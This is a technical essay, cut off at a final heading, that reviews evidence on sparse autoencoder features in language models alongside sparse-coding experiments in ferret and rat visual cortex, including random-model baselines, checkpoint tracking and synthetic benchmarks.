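Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine what the model itself uses. They predict a latent's effects from the model's weights, then test the predictions. To predict which tokens a latent makes more likely, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. To predict which tokens activate it, they multiply its encoder direction by the matrix that represents input tokens.

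Liu and Deng count a latent as "semantic" if its top tokens are similar in spelling, similar in meaning as the model represents it, and clearly ahead of other tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three criteria on the output side. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, so they don't estimate how many latents have a meaning. Each cut-off is the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents pass each criterion by definition. If the criteria were independent, 12.5% of that layer's latents would pass all three, and if the criteria always agreed, 50% would.

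In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the early layers matched a coherent set of output tokens, but over half of those in the final layer did. Matches with input tokens were common in early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. A researcher who judged early latents only by the tokens they promote would wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing intelligible.

To test the output predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic latents per layer and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. They compared each latent with a non-semantic one from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic ones.

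The weights also predicted which latents affect attention in the next layer. An attention head compares a query from one token with a key from each earlier token to determine how heavily to weight that earlier token. Some latents strongly affect the query and others the key. Ablating the latents identified from the weights changed attention more than ablating matched latents did, by median ratios of 43 to 2,161 for queries and 9 to 37 for keys. A latent can therefore have a specific effect on attention even if no word describes it.

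This is stronger evidence than successful steering that the model reads a latent, because the prediction comes from the components that do the reading. However, Liu and Deng tested each latent on the text that activates it most strongly, where its effect is probably largest. The weights also cover only direct routes to the output and the next layer's attention, not the feedforward blocks. Their comparison with other latents doesn't show whether directions from a trained SAE are special. This matters because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found random baselines that did about as well as trained SAEs at causal editing.

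### Testing interactions between features

Researchers have much better access to a language model than to cortex. They know every weight, can edit any direction by an exact amount, and can rerun the same text with no noise between trials. Chettih and Harvey had noisy measurements and knew almost none of the connections, but they tested a prediction about how one neuron affects another, and a rival theory predicted an effect of the opposite sign.

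AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Liu and Deng all edit one latent or direction at a time and measure the effect on the output or on attention. The equivalent in cortex would be to stimulate one neuron and check whether the mouse behaves as if it had seen that neuron's preferred stimulus. This would be useful, but it would not show whether neurons compete. Similarly, a latent can have exactly the effect described by its label even if the model never combines it with other latents in the way a researcher's explanation requires.

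The attention predictions could be extended into a test of interactions. For latent $i$ at a later token and latent $j$ at an earlier one, Liu and Deng calculate a score for each attention head:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ is what latent $i$ contributes to the query, $\mathbf{k}_j$ is what latent $j$ contributes to the key, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. A high score predicts that latent $i$ directs attention to places where latent $j$ is active. For example, latent $i$ might mark a point where a person's name belongs, and latent $j$ might mark an earlier name.

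Researchers could run the model on the same text four times: unedited, without latent $i$, without latent $j$, and without both. If $y$ is the score of the correct next token in each case, the interaction is

$$I = y - y_{-i} - y_{-j} + y_{-ij}$$

Suppose removing latent $i$ lowers the token's score by 1.0 and removing latent $j$ lowers it by 1.2. If the two contribute independently, removing both lowers it by 2.2 and the interaction is zero. If latent $i$ raises the score only through its effect on latent $j$, removing both lowers it by just 1.2 and the interaction is 1.0.

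The researchers should use the weights to choose high-scoring and low-scoring pairs before running the model. The two sets should match in how active the latents are, how often they occur together and how large their separate effects are. The researchers should measure the interaction in the model's output rather than in the head's raw attention score. The raw score is a product of query and key, so a high $s_{ij}$ produces an interaction there almost automatically. The prediction can fail at the output, because other tokens compete for the head's attention, and other heads and later layers can cancel or replace the head's contribution.

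If high-scoring pairs of latents interact more than low-scoring ones, the latents are probably parts of a computation the model carries out. If they don't, that is good evidence against the explanation that the model uses one latent to find the other, though each latent's label may still be accurate.

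## Sparseness before and after learning

No known value of sparseness marks a code as optimal, but researchers can compare a system's sparseness before and after learning. They have to predict only the direction of the change. If learning makes a code sparser, V1 activity should be sparser in adult animals than in young ones. Researchers can make the same comparison in language models because developers can save copies of a model (checkpoints) throughout training, including before it starts.

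### Ferrets from eye opening to adulthood

Berkes and colleagues first checked that a sparse coding model becomes sparser as it learns. Their version of the 1996 model had 48 units and started with a random dictionary. At several stages of training, they gave it 1,800 new image patches. To mimic how real neurons' responses vary from trial to trial, they drew 50 samples of the units' activities for each patch. Combinations of activities that explained the patch better were more likely to be drawn. Lifetime, population and activity sparseness all rose steadily during training.

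They then recorded from V1 in 15 awake ferrets aged from 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Each ferret watched scenes from the trailer for *The Matrix* for a total of 25 minutes. All three measures fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that every older ferret had a lower value than every younger one. The youngest group differed significantly from the oldest on all three measures.

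Activity across electrodes also became more statistically dependent with age. Berkes and colleagues think this explains the fall in population sparseness. The increase in dependence also counts against the broader idea that V1 learns to remove redundancy, which predicts that neurons become more independent.

The ferrets were probably still learning during this period, but not the same thing as the model. According to *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity*, neurons in ferret visual cortex already have robust orientation selectivity at eye opening. Selectivity for the direction of motion emerges over the following weeks and requires visual experience. The model starts with random patterns and learns orientation from still images, which the ferrets had largely finished doing. It does not learn the motion tuning that the ferrets had yet to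 develop.

The youngest ferrets may also have had high lifetime sparseness for a reason unrelated to vision. *Early Development of Network Oscillations in the Ferret Visual Cortex* reports that spontaneous activity consists of short bursts separated by near silence before eye opening, and is more continuous afterwards. If a neuron fires only in bursts that fill a fifth of the time, its lifetime sparseness is at least 0.8, even if the film has no effect on it. However, the end of bursting doesn't easily explain the fall in population sparseness, because neurons that burst together have low population sparseness.

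Another problem is that most electrodes picked up several neurons at once. Berkes and colleagues argue that this lowers the absolute sparseness values but doesn't affect comparisons between ages. That is true only if electrodes pick up about the same number of active neurons at every age. Suppose each neuron fires independently in 5% of time bins. Lifetime sparseness is then 0.95 for a single neuron, 0.83 for the sum of four and 0.70 for the sum of eight. If an electrode picks up four active neurons in a young ferret and eight in an adult, measured sparseness falls from 0.83 to 0.70 even though each neuron fires just as sparsely.

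### Rats under anaesthesia

The second prediction concerned competition between units, which selects a sparse explanation of an image from the many possible explanations. Berkes and colleagues illustrate this with an input $y = x_1 + 1.3\,x_2$. If $y = 2$, the activities could be, for example, $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1.54)$ or $(1, 0.77)$. The first two are more probable under the sparse prior. If the connections between the units are weakened, each unit responds as if it alone accounted for the input, so both become active. Weakening these connections in the trained model reduced all three measures of sparseness.

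Berkes and colleagues used anaesthesia to weaken the connections in real cortex. They cite evidence that low concentrations of the anaesthetic isoflurane leave visual input to cortex mostly intact but disrupt signals within cortex and feedback from higher areas. Sparseness should therefore fall under anaesthesia. They made 39 recordings, mostly of several neurons each, in 3 adult rats. The rats watched a film of a walk through the woods while awake and at four levels of anaesthesia. All three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened.

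To check that visual signals still reached cortex under anaesthesia, the researchers also showed the rats a screen that flashed 3.75 times per second. Anaesthesia weakened both the response to the flashes and the background activity, and the ratio between them did not change significantly. The cortex therefore still received some visual signal, but a flashing screen is too crude to show whether the finer detail in the film got through equally well.

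A more serious concern is that isoflurane lowers firing rates, which can raise measured sparseness by itself. If a unit fires at random, with an average of $m$ spikes per time bin, its lifetime sparseness is about

$$S_{\mathrm{TR}} \approx \frac{1}{1+m}$$

Berkes and colleagues counted the rats' spikes in bins of 25 milliseconds. With bins this short, a unit that fires at random at 20 spikes per second has a lifetime sparseness of 0.67, and halving its rate raises this to 0.80 because more bins are empty. Berkes and colleagues are right that multiplying every firing rate by the same number leaves the measure unchanged, but this applies to the underlying rates and not to spike counts in short bins.

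Population sparseness has a similar problem. Berkes and colleagues discarded bins with no spikes, and at low firing rates most of the remaining bins contain a single spike, which gives the maximum sparseness of 1. They could test how much this matters by randomly deleting spikes from the awake recordings until the rates match those under anaesthesia, and then recalculating sparseness.

An anaesthetised cortex uses fewer spikes, so it is sparser in the sense relevant to the energy argument. But if lower firing rates explain most of the result, the experiment provides little evidence about whether neurons compete.

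### Sparse coding models that become less sparse

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that the ferret result doesn't contradict sparse coding. They used SAILnet, which adjusts each unit's threshold to keep its average firing rate near a target. They trained two networks that differed only in their starting conditions. To imitate the ferret recordings, they summed the activity of random groups of eight units.

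The first network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so it was very sparse at first. As training brought its firing rates up to the target, all three measures of sparseness fell. The second network started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, and it became sparser with training. Both ended with similar sparseness and with localised, oriented receptive fields.

Zylberberg and DeWeese compared these fields with 250 from macaque V1 by moving, rotating and rescaling each model field to find the best match for each macaque field. The two networks matched the macaque data equally well, though slightly less well than the macaque fields matched one another. We therefore can't tell from the final receptive fields whether sparseness rose or fell during learning.

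They found the same behaviour in Olshausen and Field's own code for the 1996 model when they changed only the size of the random patterns in the starting dictionary. The model became sparser during training when the patterns were large and less sparse when they were small.

We can see why by considering a single unit whose dictionary element has length $s$. Suppose the image contains an amount $x$ of the unit's pattern. With an absolute-value penalty, the best activity is

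$$a = \frac{s\,x-\lambda}{s^2} \quad\text{if } x > \frac{\lambda}{s}, \text{ and zero otherwise}$$

If $\lambda = 0.1$, a unit with an element of length 1 becomes active when $x$ exceeds 0.1, while a unit with an element of length 0.2 stays inactive until $x$ exceeds 0.5. A smaller element needs a larger activity to describe the image, and the penalty on activity keeps the unit inactive unless the element matches the image well. As training makes the elements longer, more units become active.

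### The cost of allowing both directions

Zylberberg and DeWeese's reply shows that sparse coding models don't have to become sparser as they learn, so the ferret data can't rule out a sparse code in adult V1. But the title of the original paper, *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, is still accurate, because nothing in the exchange is evidence that V1 optimises sparseness. The reply also doesn't explain the anaesthesia result. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that the differences between awake and anaesthetised V1, and the growing correlations between neurons, may be further challenges for sparse coding.

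The sparse coding objective does not require sparseness to rise during learning. Learning lowers $E$ as a whole, so the activity penalty can increase if the reconstruction error falls by more. A better prediction is that an adult V1 represents images more accurately than a younger one for a given amount of activity. Researchers could test this by decoding the film from the recordings at each age and comparing accuracy at matched spike counts.

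If sparse coding allows sparseness to either rise or fall with age, though, a rise supports it less. Suppose a rise and a fall are equally likely under rival theories. If a fall had only a 5% chance under sparse coding, the ferret result would reduce the odds in favour of sparse coding by a factor of ten. If a rise and a fall are equally likely under sparse coding too, the ferret result doesn't change those odds, but a rise wouldn't have changed them either.

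The theory could become testable again if modellers based the starting conditions on measurements. In SAILnet, sparseness falls if the network starts with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so physiologists could check whether ferret V1 is like this at eye opening. In rodents, however, *Developmental Emergence of Sparse Coding* (Rahmati, Kirmse and colleagues, 2017) describes a steep increase in inhibitory synapses during early development and a large drop in membrane resistance, which makes neurons harder to excite. A young rodent's cortex therefore resembles the SAILnet network that became sparser. This is not a direct test, because ferrets may differ from rodents and many of these changes happen before or around eye opening.

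Sparseness can also rise without visual learning. In rodents, spontaneous activity changes from large synchronised bursts to sparser firing around the time the eyes open, and Rahmati and colleagues report that this change is largely independent of sensory input. In *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*, Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) studied young mice, focusing on events when at least 80% of the imaged neurons fire together. They found that the size of these events adapts to recent activity, and in their model this adaptation makes spontaneous activity sparser over development. These results concern activity without a stimulus, so they don't contradict the ferret data, but they show that maturing circuits can become sparser for reasons unrelated to representing images.

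### Sparse neurons during language model training

The direction of change is no better a guide in language models than in the brain. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that the share of hidden units active on each token drops early in training, first in the last layer and then in the earlier layers, almost in order. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports that with more training data, models that use ReLU activate a smaller share of their neurons, while models that use SiLU, a smoother function, activate a larger share. The two kinds of model perform comparably.

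Whether neurons become sparser depends at least partly on an engineering choice that has little effect on how well the model predicts text. Under superposition, the number of active neurons also doesn't equal the number of active features. Researchers have therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare models before and after training.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual SAE scores can tell a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

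- the normal trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as in the trained model;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- a control in which a token gets a new random embedding every time it appears.

They scored the labels with a task called fuzzing. A language model reads a latent's label and several passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE.

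| Measure | Randomised models compared with the trained model |
|---|---|
| Label score | Similar in many settings, and overlapping in the largest model; lower in the smallest |
| Reconstruction (explained variance, cosine similarity) | Broadly similar |
| Total latent activity | Closer when the random weights kept the trained scale than at step 0 |
| Variety of tokens that activate a latent | Lower, and without the trained model's increase in later layers |
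| Language model's loss after reconstruction | Not comparable, because a randomised model predicts badly with or without an SAE |

The control's label scores were near chance, and its reconstruction was often much worse. Unlike the control, a randomised model still gives every occurrence of a token the same embedding. Random layers transform this embedding without destroying it, so an SAE can assign a latent to the token.

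In one randomised model, for instance, a latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A large SAE can have many latents that respond to single tokens in this way. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had 262,144 latents, about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while those for the smallest had 32,768. This may partly explain why label scores for random models improved with size.

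The measure that did separate trained from randomised models is the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, calculated from its strongest examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful, because the control's latents had consistently high entropy but made no sense. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and a good label score. These latents responded to varied words that had something in common.

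Heap and colleagues also suggest two reasons why random networks look sparse. If the input to a layer is a mixture of a few sparse features, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a mixture of the same features in different directions. Random networks may also make data look sparser than it is. When the researchers passed normally distributed noise through a small random network, an SAE could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input contained real sparse features. Good sparse reconstruction of a trained model's activations may therefore partly reflect the architecture.

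### Replies to the random-model result

Bricken and colleagues tried a randomised one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token latents but couldn't make sense of most of the others, and label scores did distinguish the random model from the trained one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which the gap between random and trained models was larger for small models. They also cite work on chess models by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because words for particular concepts are already rare in the input, whereas a useful chess concept needn't be.

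In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters blamed the evaluation method. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label because the right label is just the token. The same commenter would not expect to find, for example, a latent that tracks position in the text in a random model. But one reply accepted the more worrying interpretation, that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model.

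The criticism of the scores is correct, and Heap and colleagues largely agree with it. They claim that average label scores can't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra. A score of 0.8 is impressive only if a random model scores much lower, such as 0.5 rather than 0.79. This still matters a lot for earlier work, since many studies used such scores as their main evidence.

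The choice of untrained model also matters, much as starting conditions mattered for SAILnet. Models with randomised weights resembled the trained model more than the real step-0 model did, probably because they kept the scale of the trained weights. Comparing the trained model with step 0 therefore mixes the effects of learning with those of a general change in scale.

### Following latents across checkpoints

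Studies from 2025 and 2026 follow latents throughout training, not only at its start and end. For *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints of a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They sorted 100 latents per checkpoint by hand. Early latents mostly fired on seemingly random fragments. By step 10,000, many responded to a single token, such as "known". By the end of training, at step 988,240, more latents responded to a concept in either language, such as defining a term.

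This order is plausible, but it seems to conflict with Heap and colleagues' finding that SAEs on untrained models already have latents that clearly respond to single tokens. Inaba and colleagues used smaller dictionaries relative to the size of the model, with 16 latents per dimension instead of 64, so one latent may have had to represent several tokens. Their earliest checkpoint also came after 10 training steps, not before training. Until someone runs both analyses on the same checkpoints, the early "uninterpretable" stage could be partly a product of the SAE.

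Using the final checkpoint's SAE on all the earlier checkpoints isn't a good alternative. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the matrix that Pythia-160M uses to turn its final activations into token scores. An SAE trained on the last version of this matrix failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint reconstructed it well, but needed many more active latents than a dictionary trained on all the checkpoints together. If a final SAE fails on an early checkpoint, that doesn't show that the early model was less sparse, because its directions may just have been different.

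When each checkpoint has its own SAE, researchers have to decide which latents are the same across checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched latents whose activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5, and counted a newly active latent with no match as a "birth". Births were about 40 times as frequent per training step in the first 1% of training as afterwards.

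Much of this drop could come from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents, though by a different criterion. Suppose that each comparison of two checkpoints produces the same number of false births. The first comparison covers 1,000 training steps and the other five average 28,400, so the birth rate per step would appear to fall about 28-fold even if the model never changed. A baseline would require counting the "births" between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

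Stecher and colleagues' main claim is about roughly 50 latents in each model that persist through most of training, which they call carriers. Seed noise is less likely to explain these, because it tends to break matches rather than create long chains of them. Removing all 51 carriers from Pythia-160M raised its loss by 0.90, while removing similar but less persistent latents raised it by 0.57. But the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively.

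About a third of the eventual carriers were already weakly active at step 0. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training partly amplifies structure in the random weights. Given Heap and colleagues' results, some of this structure may come from the tokens. This is more plausible because the carriers with the largest effect respond to low-level properties of the text, such as byte boundaries. The method also ignores latents active on less than 0.5% of tokens, so it would miss one like Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script.

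Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided matching by training a crosscoder, which has a single set of latents for several checkpoints. Each checkpoint $c$ has its own encoder and decoder, but the activity of the latents is shared:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{e}\,\mathbf{x}_c + \mathbf{b}_e\Big)$$

They then estimated how much removing each latent would hurt the model's ability to choose the right verb form at each checkpoint, and calculated each checkpoint's share of that latent's total effect. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on a grammar benchmark rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. A latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens.

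This is better evidence of learning than a change in label scores, because it links a latent to a skill the model acquires at a known time. But the shares don't show the size of the effect, so a latent that barely matters at any checkpoint can still have a 99% share at one of them. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by examining only the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The shared activity also makes it hard to tell when a latent first appeared, because a later checkpoint's activations can switch on a latent that the earlier checkpoint's activations could not.

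None of these studies has repeated Berkes and colleagues' comparison for a language model's features. Inaba and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues both fixed the number of active latents at 32, so sparseness could not change between checkpoints. They could instead have tested whether 32 latents explain more of the variance as training proceeds. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement over an untrained model might be small, even as the latents change from representing single tokens to representing concepts.

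## Tests with random controls and known features

SAEs can get good label scores even on untrained transformers, so Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with randomised baselines. Randomising the transformer tests whether a score depends on what the transformer has learned. Researchers can also keep the trained transformer and randomise part of the SAE, which tests whether the score depends on what the SAE has learned. Another test is to build synthetic activations from known features and count how many the SAE finds. Olshausen and Field ran a similar test in 1996 with artificial images, and their algorithm found the right components each time. SAEs have done less well on larger tests of this kind.

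### A synthetic test with 3,200 features

For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. They built each activation as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. On average, 20 features were active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

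In one version of the test, all 3,200 features were equally common, and TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although these three types explained about 67% of the variance. In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents in SAEs for language models. Here all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

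The 7–9% of features that the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features could still describe most of what happens on a typical input, but it would be a poor tool for finding rare features, which may matter most to a safety researcher.

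Frequency can't explain the failures in the test where all features were equally common. TopK succeeded in that test, so the activations contained enough information to find the features, and the other three types failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves fewer alternative descriptions that training could settle on.

The test also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, the interference on a simple readout has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. In the earlier example with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it was 0.16. Nobody knows how much interference there is in a language model, so the 7–9% is not an estimate of the share of real features that SAEs find there.

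### Why explained variance is weak evidence

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had shown that an SAE with the wrong features can reconstruct activations better than one with the right features, but only when its L0 was too low. Korznikov and colleagues set L0 correctly, and their SAE still reached an explained variance of about 0.7 without having the right features.

Suppose an SAE has a completely random dictionary of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. The direction that best matches an activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. If we add latents one at a time and each accounts for only 8% of what is left, 20 latents explain about 81% of the squared length. An ordinary encoder doesn't choose latents this well, but random directions can explain this much because the choice of latents carries so much information.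 Recording which 20 of the 3,200 are active takes about 172 bits, whatever the directions are.

High explained variance is therefore good evidence that an SAE has captured much of the activation, but not that its latents are the right ones. Low explained variance is more informative, because an SAE that reconstructs badly must be missing something.

### SynthSAEBench and its two measures of recovery

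Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to be larger and more realistic than earlier synthetic tests. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The most common feature is active on up to 40% of samples, and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. For example, "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" could not be active at the same time as its sibling "bird". Features outside the trees can also be correlated.

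The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs latents with true features, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the MCC is the average over the pairs:

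$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)}|\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a latent's decoder direction, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of the true feature paired with it. With 4,096 latents, the MCC is an average over only 4,096 pairs, so it could be 1 even if the SAE missed three-quarters of the features. Korznikov and colleagues instead measure the share of all features recovered.

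The other measure is the F1 score, which compares timing. It combines precision and recall for each latent, treated as a detector of the feature whose direction it matches best:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The imaginary latent for French text, with 80% precision and 24% recall, would score only 0.37. A latent can also have nearly the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so it helps to measure both its direction and when it fires.

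Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did badly on both. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a separate linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. These averaged 0.974, so a linear readout can detect the features almost perfectly when trained with labels. The SAEs had no labels, but the gap shows that they missed information that was available.

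Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and measured how similar the learned features were to the true ones. TopK with an L0 of 20 explained 89.7% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.64. BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained 89.1%, but its average similarity was 0.49. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest similarity, although they had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which didn't include plain TopK. The two teams trained and scored their SAEs differently, so I would not trust either ranking on its own.

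### What synthetic tests can show about language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when features are sparse and linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. They conclude that the problem lies in the SAE and its training rather than in the hypothesis that models represent features as directions.

SAEs fail in this test even though every feature is a direction, so features that aren't directions can't be the only reason they fail. But the conclusion about language models follows only if real activations are at least as hard to decompose as the synthetic ones, and they could be easier in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that a more realistic setting would only make their test harder. That seems doubtful, because difficulty also depends on how crowded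 the features are. A feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench and roughly 0.36 in the 100-dimensional test.

Success on synthetic activations would prove even less, because researchers construct them as sparse combinations of directions. An SAE that recovered every feature would show only that the method works if a language model's activations have the same structure. The method could still give a misleading description of a model that represents days of the week as a circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and also that they don't know how to set the number of features, their correlations or their overlap.

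Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have some evidence that their synthetic data resemble language model activations. SAEs trained on the data reproduce several patterns seen in SAEs trained on language models, such as the strengths and weaknesses of Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. But data built on other assumptions might reproduce the same patterns. They propose building synthetic models under several hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each with how SAEs train on language models, which would start to test the hypothesis behind their data.

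A method can also look better on a small synthetic test than on a large one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classical dictionary learning came close to the true directions on data with 100 features, while SAEs stalled farther from them. Neither method came close on data with 5,000 features.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations nobody can count the recovered features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

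- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions that never change. Each latent can learn only its threshold and its decoder direction.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. The researchers suspected that most of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments to random directions, which led them to the soft-frozen control.

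They trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 latents per dimension. In their summary, the controls scored 0.87 on labelling, measured by detection scoring, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Thescores were 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with the single best latent for each concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test was RAVEL, in which a successful edit might change the model's output to place Paris in Japan but leave French as the language spoken there.

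These pairs come from different controls, so together they make the controls look stronger than any single one is. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
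| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close on probing but not on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on labelling. The frozen encoder did much worse there, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

"Match" is also a strong word for these results. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across both models and three layers. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

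### How random the controls are

A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction still leaves a soft-frozen latent a good deal of freedom. A direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed region around any of the 73,728 starting directions, so no latent can match the feature exactly. But a latent may not need an exact match to be useful, and many latents can combine their adjustments.

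Suppose that 160 latents are active at equal strength, and each must keep a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its random starting direction. The learned part of each unit-length direction then has a length of only 0.31. The random parts mostly cancel when added, so their sum has a length of about $0.95\sqrt{160}\approx12$. If the learned parts all pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of about 50. The learned parts could therefore dominate the reconstruction even though each latent stays close to its random starting direction.

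Korznikov and colleagues' own results suggest that these adjustments matter:

| Decoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fully frozen, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Freezing the decoder completely lowers both explained variance and editing performance more than all the earlier restrictions combined. The soft-frozen decoder is a good way to test whether latents have to move far from where they start, but a poor way to test whether an SAE has to learn its decoder at all.

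In the main comparison, the researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same correlations as the real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570. This is a sensible way to measure what learning adds beyond those correlations, but even this control isn't purely random, because it contains some information about the model.

### Whether equal scores mean that the features are unreal

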